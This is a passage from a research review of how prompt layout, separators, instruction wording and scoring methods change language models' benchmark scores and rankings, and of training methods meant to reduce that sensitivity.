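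Sclar and colleagues found no layouts that were good for every model. A layout that did worse than another with one model also did worse with a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The choice of layout can therefore favour one model over another. When one of the two Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters led the other by at least 2 points in one layout, it trailed by at least 2 points in a different layout 14% of the time. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

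The separator after a field name and the numbering style of options (such as letters or Roman numerals) sometimes had a consistent effect on the result within a task. Capitalisation and the brackets around option markers had almost no consistent effect, but changing them could still matter in combination with other choices.

The study concentrated on classification, but scores on text generation varied too. With the smallest Llama 2 and five examples, the ROUGE-L spread was about 10 points or more on a quarter of 17 tasks with sentence-length answers. These figures are harder to interpret because ROUGE-L measures only word overlap.

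Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between one solved example and the next. They tried 30 characters, including a line break, a comma, "#" and "?". These are the accuracies on MMLU, with the spread on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, for comparison:

| Model | MMLU, best separator | MMLU, worst separator | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread |
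|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 | 41.5 | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 33.0 | 45.6 | – |

All five models had large spreads on MMLU, but the four tested on ARC-Challenge had much smaller ones there, so a model's spread on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its spread on another. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller spreads. On CommonsenseQA, the larger Llama had a spread of 40 points and the smaller one 29.

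GPT-4o's figure depends heavily on one separator, the question mark, which gave the score of 33.0 and accounts for more than half of the variance. The model's average over the 30 separators was 69.3. A user who picked a separator at random would usually see a much smaller effect.

Su and colleagues also report that choosing the right separator can put any model in the lead on MMLU. This can only be true of the three smaller models, because Llama-3.1-70B's worst score is well above Llama-3.1-8B's best. It is still a serious problem for anyone comparing models of similar size.

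Some of these separators, such as a space or a question mark, can leave it unclear where one example ends and the next begins, because they also occur inside the examples. In one test with arbitrary labels, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. A person might also find the version with spaces harder to read, though probably not to that extent.

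### Wording

Models trained on a fixed set of instruction templates might do well only with those templates. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested this by asking 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions for MMLU and for tasks from BIG-bench. They compared these with instructions from the models' own training collections. The prompts had no solved examples, and the answer was the option with the highest probability. The overall accuracies were:

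| Model | Instructions seen in training | New instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (3 billion) | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion) | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 |
| T0++ (11 billion) | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca (13 billion) | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 |

The average loss in this table is 3.8 points. The paper's text gives larger figures, an average of more than five points and 6.9 points for the largest Flan-T5, but its table doesn't support them.

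The losses also varied by task, which the averages don't show. Most models lost less than a point on MMLU. But on BIG-bench tasks with several categories, the smaller Alpaca fell from 32.1 to 16.4, and on yes-or-no tasks T0++ fell from 66.1 to 54.7. Sun and colleagues suggest that MMLU suffered less because its new instructions resembled the training ones. They found some support for this in the models' internal representations, but the overall relation between similarity and accuracy was weak.

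For the larger Flan-T5, which new instruction it was given mattered more than whether the instruction was new. Its accuracy was 2.2 points lower on average with new instructions than with familiar ones, but the standard deviation across the new instructions was 5.2 points, compared with 2.1 across the familiar ones. Some of the students' instructions must therefore have worked as well as the familiar ones or better.

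The two sets differed in more than familiarity. The training instructions were general templates for a type of task, whereas the students wrote most of theirs for a particular task. Other evidence still suggests that familiarity matters. On seven BIG-bench datasets, the larger Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one, which resembles the earlier results with misleading prompts.

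Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, asked whether rewording the instruction changes which model performs best. For 25 of their 39 tasks, they used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instruction and checked every paraphrase by hand. This left about 240 paraphrases per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and about 175 per task for BIG-bench Hard. They then ran up to 16 instruction-tuned open models on 100 instances per paraphrase.

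To measure how far the rankings agreed, they used Kendall's W. If m paraphrases each produce a ranking of n models, R_i is the sum of the ranks of model i, and R̄ is the average of these sums, then

W = 12 × Σ (R_i − R̄)² / (m² × (n³ − n)).

W is 1 when every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. Suppose two paraphrases rank three models A, B, C and B, A, C. The sums are 3, 3 and 6, with an average of 4, so

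W = 12 × (1 + 1 + 4) / (4 × 24) = 0.75.

For the LMENTRY tasks, W was between 0.27 and 0.54, so a ranking based on one wording is a poor predictor of the ranking under another. Agreement was higher for BIG-bench Hard, where W ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, but individual paraphrases could still produce very different rankings. On one of these tasks, T0++ ranked first of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

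That pair isn't typical, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose it from the more than 15,000 pairs that 175 paraphrases form as the one that ranked the models most differently on the task. Models of similar ability can also swap places by chance when each paraphrase is tested on only 100 instances. But chance doesn't explain everything, because performance differed significantly between paraphrases on 21 of the 25 tasks.

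Changing even one word could affect performance, and the effect varied by model. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of a 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of the 3-billion-parameter version by 46%.

The researchers scored BIG-bench answers by exact match, but for BIG-bench Hard they added an example of the answer format to every prompt. This may be one reason the BIG-bench Hard rankings were more stable than LMENTRY's, although the tasks and models also differed.

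### How much of the variation comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the models. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. GPT-4o wrote the templates, which differ in wording, option markers and how they request an answer, so the experiment varies wording and layout together.

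The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The first used fixed rules, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing the probabilities of the options. This can go wrong if the model would naturally begin with something like "The correct answer is". The second used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

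On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% under the fixed rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The intended figure is probably 1.7.)

The rankings became more stable too. Hua and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates and took the average. If d_k is the difference between the ranks of model k under two templates and K is the number of models, then

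ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d_k² / (K × (K² − 1)).

With four models, an identical ranking gives 1 and swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. The averages below compare the same models under both kinds of scoring, four on most benchmarks and seven on MATH:

| Benchmark | Fixed rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
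| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The fixed rule for MATH used algebra software to recognise different ways of writing the same answer, and it gave rankings as stable as the judge's. This indicates that the problem is poor rules rather than the use of rules in general.

The GPQA results support the argument least. A correlation of 0.50 means the ranking of the four models still changed a lot between templates. Adding the three proprietary models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because they were stronger and stayed ahead of the others whatever the template. Using a judge may therefore make it safe to compare models of very different ability, but not necessarily models of similar ability.

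A comparison with the study of separators by Su and colleagues also suggests that fixed rules can miss many correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% in that study and 83% with the judge, while Gemma-2-9B averaged 61% and 90%. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this, but gaps of almost 40 and 30 points are hard to explain by ability alone.

### Individual answers

A model's average score can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people check the responses to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model for each benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. The share was 88% for short factual questions, 86% for ARC-Challenge and 52% for GPQA. Wording or layout changed whether the answer was correct on about a quarter of all questions and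 almost half of those in GPQA.

Hua and colleagues present these results as further evidence that templates have "minimal impact". That is too generous for GPQA, but agreement across all 12 templates is also a demanding standard, because a single different result breaks it. A fairer measure is how often two templates disagree. It can be worked out from Fleiss' kappa, which the researchers report for each benchmark. If p is the model's accuracy, then

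share of questions on which two templates disagree = (1 − kappa) × 2p(1 − p).

For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, kappa was 0.77 and accuracy about 0.90, so two random templates would give different results on about 4% of questions. For GPQA, kappa was 0.67, so they would give different results on at most about 16% of questions, whatever the accuracy. A user who rewords one hard question therefore has a real chance of getting a different result, but usually won't.

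*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes. The researchers reworded the test inputs, which were the problems themselves, and left the task the same. The rewordings changed the style or a name, added a persona, or reorganised the text. One language model wrote them, a second discarded any that no longer had the original answer, and a third judged the responses. The researchers tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem.

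They define a best and a worst case for each model:

best = reported accuracy + share of problems that went from wrong to right at least once

worst = reported accuracy − share of problems that went from right to wrong at least once.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a reported accuracy of 93.4%, a best case of 99.2% and a worst case of 38.2%. The gap between best and worst averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks.

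The worst case counts a problem as solved only if the model solves it in every version. It therefore shows how many answers are fragile, not what a model would score with an unlucky wording, and it can be very low even if the average hardly changes. Suppose each rewording had an independent 5% chance of breaking a correct answer. Accuracy under any one set of rewordings would fall by only about 5%, but 20 rewordings would break 64% of the correct answers at least once. Phi-4 lost 59% in the worst case.

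However, single kinds of rewording also caused many errors. Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made models get 48.9% of their originally correct answers wrong, and rewriting it in the style of a program did so for 41.2%. Adding whitespace, which changes no words, did so for 11.7%. That last figure is a rough estimate of the share of correct answers that almost any change to the prompt would make wrong, because a model that only just solves a problem may work through it differently after a trivial edit.

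Some of the worst rewordings may have changed the problem. In one original problem, the third of four books is 5 mm thinner than the second. In the reworded version, the question is how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, which Thakur and colleagues count as an error. The published example is abridged, but if the omitted part doesn't give the 5 mm, Phi-4 was right. The researchers acknowledge that nobody checked the validator or the judge against human opinion. When they used other models in these roles, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%.

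They also conclude that sensitivity to phrasing doesn't decrease as models improve, because strong models lose more correct answers than they gain. That imbalance is largely arithmetic, since a model that starts with 95% of its answers right can gain at most 5 points but can lose 95. But on GSM8K, about 40% of correct answers stayed correct under every rewording for the two strongest models, compared with under 10% for the three weakest. By this measure, stronger models were more robust, though still far from reliable.

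The most harmful kinds of rewording were largely the same across the eight models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. But a layout that was good for one model was only slightly more likely than chance to be good for another. One explanation is that some rewordings make a problem harder to follow, while the effect of a colon or a line break depends on the details of a model's training. Rewordings that accidentally changed the correct answer would also hurt every model, which would raise the correlation.

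### Exact requirements

A judge that scores only meaning may miss failures that matter to a user. If a program needs "12" and the model writes "The total comes to twelve", a person would accept the answer but the program may crash. If the instruction asked for only a number, the model has also failed to follow it. Whether a badly formatted answer is a scoring error or a real failure therefore depends on what the instruction required and who or what will use the output.

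Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, avoid this question by testing requirements that leave no room for interpretation. Their test suite, WISE, has 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Only the sentence stating the requirement changes, while the request, the required number and the word-counting program stay fixed. Each model answered every version three times.

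The table gives the share of answers with exactly the right number of words, averaged over eleven models. It combines two runs, in which the first wording scored 49.5% and 49.2%. Each change is measured against the first wording's score in the same run.

| Instruction | Followed (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1 | +0.7 |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5 | – |
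| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9 | −2.6 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8 | −8.6 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0 | −10.4 |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | 36.9 | −12.2 |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" | 34.0 | −15.2 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9 | −20.5 |
| "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N" | 25.2 | −23.9 |
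| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7 | −30.5 |

The results don't fit well with the obvious explanation, that models have trouble with negative instructions. Two of the negative versions did about as well as the positive one. Zhan and colleagues also tested two more positive versions on nine of the models. Scores fell by 6.7 points with "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" and by 18.2 with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which moves the number to the end. The second drop was almost as large as the 21.1 points for an "avoid" version. Some of it may come from the sentence's length, since scores also fell with the other long version, where "words" follows the number.

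The twelve sentences do follow another pattern. The four that contain the phrase "exactly N words" lost at most 6.7 points, the four that contain "N words" without "exactly" lost between 8.6 and 15.2, and the four that end with the number alone lost between 18.2 and 30.5. Perhaps models respond best to phrases that were common in their training data. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a pattern found after the fact in twelve sentences could be a coincidence.

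The averages also hide large differences between models. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%. Opus scored much lower with other versions, getting 35.7% when the number came at the end of a positive sentence and 24.0% with "Use no word count except N".

Such differences change the rankings. With "Use no word count except N", Opus dropped from first place to fifth, and 24.1% of model pairs changed order compared with the positive version. For the other four negative versions in the same run, the figure was between 7.4% and 18.5%. Some of these changes are noise, since the positive version appeared in both runs with the same wording, and 5 of the 55 pairs (9.1%) still changed order in the published scores. The lowest figures are therefore about what repetition alone would produce, but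 24.1% is well above that.

People mostly understood all six wordings the same way. Five annotators judged whether each wording required exactly N words, and at least 90% of the judgments for every wording were yes. They were unanimous about both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models followed the second 12.2 points less often. The annotators didn't write any answers, so it is unknown whether people would also make more mistakes with the awkward wordings.

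Other requirements gave mixed results. Zhan and colleagues asked six models to use a given keyword exactly once. The models succeeded 77.4% of the time with a positive instruction and 44.3% with an "avoid" version. Most "avoid" failures omitted the keyword, so the models may have treated the instruction as a ban on the word. When the requirement was a range of 8 to 12 words instead of an exact number, the "avoid" version reduced compliance only from 89.4% to 80.6%.

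When the requirement was to output only valid JSON (a structured data format) with certain fields, the "avoid" version passed more often, at 20.6% compared with 13.1%. This gain came entirely from GPT-4o mini, whose pass rate rose from 7% to 55%. Three of the other models almost never passed with any wording.

WISE covers a narrow kind of instruction, with very short answers and no system prompt. The researchers excluded two Gemini models from the main results because their saved outputs were about three words long whatever the required number, possibly because of a fault in how they were collected. They also left two other models out of the test with the additional positive sentences. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so it couldn't draft an answer and count the words first. Exact counting was hard for most models even with the best wording. Wording had a smaller effect for the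 8-to-12-word range, which suggests that it matters most when a task is near the limit of what a model can do.

The failures in WISE help explain why its results differ from the judge's. Asked for the largest planet in five words, DeepSeek Chat wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet" with the positive instruction and just "Jupiter" with one of the "avoid" versions. GPT-5.5 similarly shortened "Gold's chemical symbol is Au" to "Au". All four answers were factually correct, so a judge of content would have accepted them, but the two one-word answers failed the word count.

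Wording seems to affect the correctness of content less than exact compliance with instructions. On ARC-Challenge, the seven models judged by Gemini had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2 points across templates, while in WISE changing the instruction sentence often lowered scores by 10 to 30 points. The task is clear from a science question itself, but a required word count appears only in the instruction, so nothing else in the prompt can correct a misreading.

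The two figures come from different models and tasks, and some of the WISE sentences are more awkward than any paraphrase GPT-4o would write. WISE also didn't score whether the content was correct. The GPQA results suggest that content becomes less stable as questions get harder, so a direct comparison would need both scores for the same outputs, on questions hard enough that the content could also be wrong.

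## Can better-written instructions or different training reduce the effect of wording?

Training a model on several wordings of each task usually makes its results depend less on wording, but large differences remain. Rewriting an instruction can raise a model's score considerably, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording.

### Why equivalent prompts give different outputs

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain the effect by treating a language model as a mathematical function. Each layer of the model converts the prompt into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer processes further. Let h_0 and h_1 be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts at some layer, and let log π(y|h) be the log probability that the model goes on to give the next token y, such as the right answer. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a smooth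 function near a point by a straight line, so

log π(y|h_1) − log π(y|h_0) ≈ g · (h_1 − h_0).

Here g is the gradient at h_0, which measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives an approximate upper limit:

|log π(y|h_1) − log π(y|h_0)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h_1 − h_0‖.

The difference in output can't exceed the steepness multiplied by the distance between the hidden states. If the steepness is 0.05 and the distance is 20, the log probabilities differ by at most 1, so the answer can be up to 2.7 times as probable under one prompt as under the other. This bound guarantees similar outputs only if the product is small.

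Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the steepness fell from layer to layer, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70, and the limit rose. They contrast this with an image classifier in which most layers bring pictures of the same class closer together.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, and part of the growth may come from the vectors getting longer. A high limit on the difference in output also doesn't mean the difference is large, and the straight-line approximation is least reliable when the hidden states are far apart.

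They also ran a more direct test, replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model. In Qwen1.5-4B, the two prompts' log probabilities for the right answer to school science questions originally differed by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the hidden state a quarter of the way through, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three-quarters. This fits the theory, but almost any theory would predict it, because a later replacement leaves less of the original prompt's computation in place.

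In most of Liu and Chu's tests, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then synonyms. They suggest that typing errors change how the model splits words into tokens more than the other edits do.

In most of the models, the template also explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the question did. Some of this apparent sensitivity to wording is sensible, because the 12 templates give different cues about what comes next. Some end with "Answer:", so a letter should follow, while others stop after the last option, where a model could reasonably start a sentence instead.

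### Rewriting the instruction

An early study of how to rewrite long instructions for language models came from the group behind Natural-Instructions. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language*, studied GPT-3's mistakes and developed five techniques:

| Technique | What the writer does |
|---|---|
| Pattern | Replaces abstract requirements with phrases typical of a good output |
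| Itemising | Turns a paragraph into a list, and "don't" into "do" |
| Decomposition | Splits the task into steps with separate prompts |
| Restraining | Adds a statement of what the output may be |
| Specialisation | Replaces generic text with a direct description of the work |

One original instruction tells the model to write a commonsense question about a short text. It says that questions should be "LONG, INTERESTING, and COMPLEX" and "easy for humans and hard for AI machines", then lists several kinds of question to consider. GPT-3 sometimes copied lines from this list instead of writing a question about the text. The reframed version leaves out the abstract qualities and tells the model to use phrases such as "what may happen", "why might" and "what may have caused".

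The researchers tested reframing on 12 tasks from Natural-Instructions. With five examples in the prompt, the average ROUGE-L score of GPT3-instruct, a 2021 version of GPT-3, rose from 44 to 58. Without examples, it rose from 33 to 50. Choosing the best of 12 arrangements of the original instruction for each task gave only 47 with examples and 37 without. Reframing also helped the older GPT-2 models, but only about half as much as it helped the GPT-3 models.

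In classification, the score with five examples rose from 44 to 65, and restraining contributed most. In the task of classifying answers as spans, numbers or dates, restraining meant adding "Answer either Number, Date or Span?" after each question. Without this addition, GPT-3 had often answered the question instead of naming the answer type. This supports Yin and colleagues' finding that label information is the most useful part of a definition.

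Reframing took about 15 minutes per task and technique, and the writer could test drafts on GPT3-instruct with five development examples. The original instructions were not tuned this way, so some of the gain may come from adapting the text to one model. Pattern reframing also puts words from typical outputs into the prompt, which could raise ROUGE-L even if the questions were no better. Mishra and colleagues did not reword the reframed instructions to see whether the scores would hold.

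The advice to turn negative statements into positive ones may be out of date, because positive wordings did not consistently do better in the 2026 word-count tests by Zhan and colleagues.

Wahle's doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025), groups rewordings by the kind of linguistic change they make. In tests on five chat models and 120 tasks, rewording the prompt improved titles by 6.4% on average, text completions by 6.0% and summaries by 6.3%. These gains are smaller than those from reframing, which is unsurprising because reframing can add or remove requirements, while a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. Someone with a new task would still have to find out which change helps.

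### Training equivalent prompts to agree

Liu and Chu's inequality suggests bringing the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together. Sun and colleagues had already tried this in 2023. They generated paraphrases of training instructions and added a soft prompt, a set of trainable vectors that the model processes as if they were words. They also added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This term was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions P and Q differ:

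KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log [P(y) / Q(y)].

Suppose one wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while another gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19. It would be zero if the wordings gave the same probabilities.

The method improved results for both models tested, Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) and Alpaca (7 billion), and helped most with instructions that had not appeared in training. It also brought the internal representations of familiar and new instructions closer together. The full benefit required combining the paraphrases, the soft prompt and the extra loss term.

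Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) asked in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* whether extra loss terms are worth adding. They trained four base models on 48 datasets with templates from PromptSource, and tested them on 11 datasets from task types excluded from training. The baseline used one template per dataset. The alternative in the table below used all suitable templates, but only one in each batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the model's weights. "Worst" is the ROUGE-L score with the lowest-scoring template for each test dataset.

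| Model | One template: average | One template: worst | Several templates: average | Several templates: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.9 | 21.0 | 53.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.4 | 30.8 | 56.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 41.6 | 65.3 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 51.9 | 64.5 | 49.3 |

Training on several templates helped the two small models most, raising their worst scores by about 15 points, while the largest Llama's worst score fell slightly. Longer training doesn't explain the small models' gains, because training Llama-3.2-1B five times as long on one template raised its worst score only to 24.2. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank from 56% to 42% of the average score, which is still very large.

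Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested two methods that add terms to the training loss. PPCL penalises differences between the output probabilities for equivalent prompts, much like Sun and colleagues' method. CoIN trains the model to make hidden states more similar for equivalent prompts and less similar for prompts that look alike but differ in meaning. In most comparisons, neither method beat training on several templates alone, though CoIN had the best average on Qwen3-8B.

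Both methods had their intended effect, but not where it was needed. In the Llama models, PPCL made output probabilities more consistent than any other method did on the training tasks, but not on unseen ones. CoIN grouped equivalent prompts very well when the hidden state also covered the answer, but it had little or no advantage when the hidden state was taken at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to generate. The researchers tested only one method of each kind and did not fully tune the weights of the extra terms, so other versions might do better.

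Most of the remaining gap may come from the form of the answers. With one training template, Qwen3-8B's best and worst scores were 34 points apart on ROUGE-L, but only 7 points apart in accuracy based on the probabilities of the listed answers. By that measure, the average scores of all the training methods were within 0.3 points of each other. Training on several templates seems to have taught this model to answer in the expected form under more wordings, without making it better at choosing the answer.

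### What training on several wordings can cost

An experiment on writing music allows a closer comparison, because a program can check the results and the requirements stay the same when the wording changes. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write tunes in a text notation. A prompt might ask for eight bars in 3/4 time ending on E, and the rewards came from programs that checked each requirement.

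They then reworded 400 test problems. For example, "The tune must be in A minor" became "Compose the melody in the key of A minor". One version of the model had trained on a single wording of each requirement and another on three. Neither had trained on the wording used in this test. A problem counts as solved only if the tune meets every requirement.

| Model | Solved, original wording | Solved, new wording | Solved only with original | Solved only with new |
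|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.163 | 0.113 | 49 | 29 |
| Trained on one wording | 0.900 | 0.777 | 54 | 5 |
| Trained on three wordings | 0.815 | 0.797 | 21 | 14 |

Rewording lowered the performance of the model trained on one wording by 0.122, compared with 0.050 for the untrained model. For the model trained on three wordings, the drop was 0.018, too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and Tang conclude that the sensitivity to wording comes from the training distribution.

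The untrained model's average fell by only 0.050 after rewording, but its results on many individual problems changed. It solved only 65 problems with the original wording. After rewording, it failed 49 of those and solved 29 others. The average fell little because the model had few successes to lose and the new ones offset part of the loss. In total, rewording changed the outcome of 78 problems for the untrained model, 59 for the model trained on one wording and 35 for the model trained on three. Compared with no training, training on one wording therefore led to a larger fall in the average but fewer changes in individual outcomes.

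Training on three wordings reduced the drop in score from rewording mainly by lowering the score on the original wording. Compared with the model trained on one wording, this model solved 34 fewer problems in the original wording and only 8 more in the new one. On a separate set of 300 mixed problems, it scored 0.740 instead of 0.807, a difference of 0.067, although the paper's text reports 0.057. It also did worse on several other sets, including problems with four requirements.

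Both versions had the same 300 training updates, so the second had less practice with each wording. Longer training might recover some of the loss, but Liu and Tang did not test this. A user who always sends the same prompt would be better off with the version trained on one wording. For requests from the public, the choice is less clear, because the two versions did about equally well on the new wording.

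Training on one wording doesn't always lead to a large loss when the prompt is reworded. Qwen3-8B, trained with the same method, lost only 0.023. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports on 12 models trained to match stated probability distributions, always with the same template. Their results varied less across four versions of the prompt after training than before. Part of this improvement came from smaller errors overall, which leave less room for variation. The smallest Qwen models still had trouble when the numbers came in a structured data format.

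### Changing the loss or learning the instructions

Standard instruction tuning counts only the model's errors on the response and ignores how well it predicts the prompt. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave each part its own weight:

loss = −(1/N) × [λ_p × Σ log P(prompt token) + λ_r × Σ log P(response token)].

N is the number of tokens in the parts with non-zero weight. The usual method sets λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1. The researchers tried 35 combinations of weights on each of 15 model-dataset pairs, training 525 models in total. The best combination for each pair beat the usual method by an average of 6.55% on five benchmarks.

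They also measured sensitivity to spelling errors, rewording and changes of format. The usual weights gave the least sensitive model in only 1 of the 15 pairings, but this is not strong evidence against them, because any one of the 35 combinations would come first in about 1 pairing in 35 if the weights made no difference. The 6.55% will also include some luck, because it comes from the best of 35 results. The finding that lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity is more convincing. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate response weight, but found no values that worked best for every model and dataset.

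Training instructions don't have to consist of words at all. Isonuma, Mori and Sakata (2023), in *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization*, treated them as vectors that a program can adjust. They divided the 757 English training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions into 715 for training the model and 42 for improving the instructions. If θ stands for the model's weights and φ for the adjustable instructions, there are two linked problems:

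θ*(φ) = the θ with the lowest loss on the 715 tasks, using instructions φ

φ* = the φ for which θ*(φ) has the lowest loss on the 42 tasks, using ordinary definitions.

The program alternates between training the model for some steps and changing the instructions in the direction that should make the trained model better at following human-written definitions.

A T5 with 220 million parameters scored 33.8 ROUGE-L on the unseen test tasks after training with ordinary definitions, and 35.0 with the learned vectors placed before them. The gain is small but held up over eight training runs. With the learned vectors alone, the model scored only 12.0. Isonuma and colleagues attribute the gain to more varied training instructions, which is consistent with the benefit of using several templates. But they tested only one definition per task, so it is unknown whether the model also became less sensitive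 to wording.

### Writing and testing a prompt

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can write the prompt carefully and test it. For classification, the best-supported advice is to list the allowed labels and explain what each means for the task. Putting a short reminder of the labels after the input also helped GPT-3. If a program will process the answer, the prompt should also give the exact format.

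The next step is to test several wordings on the intended model, because it is hard to predict whether wording will matter. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark for the novelty of models' outputs, compared six wordings of one prompt. The rank correlation of the models' scores between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97 (median 0.75), so the choice of wording could change which model scored higher. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about whether to deal first with a living being or an object, and found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices.

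The best wording in a comparison usually scores highest partly by luck, so anyone who picks it should measure its final score on fresh instances. A published evaluation should report the number of wordings tested and the mean and worst scores. With one training template, for example, Llama-3.2-1B scored 62.9 with the best test templates, but its mean was 47.9 and its worst score was 21.0.
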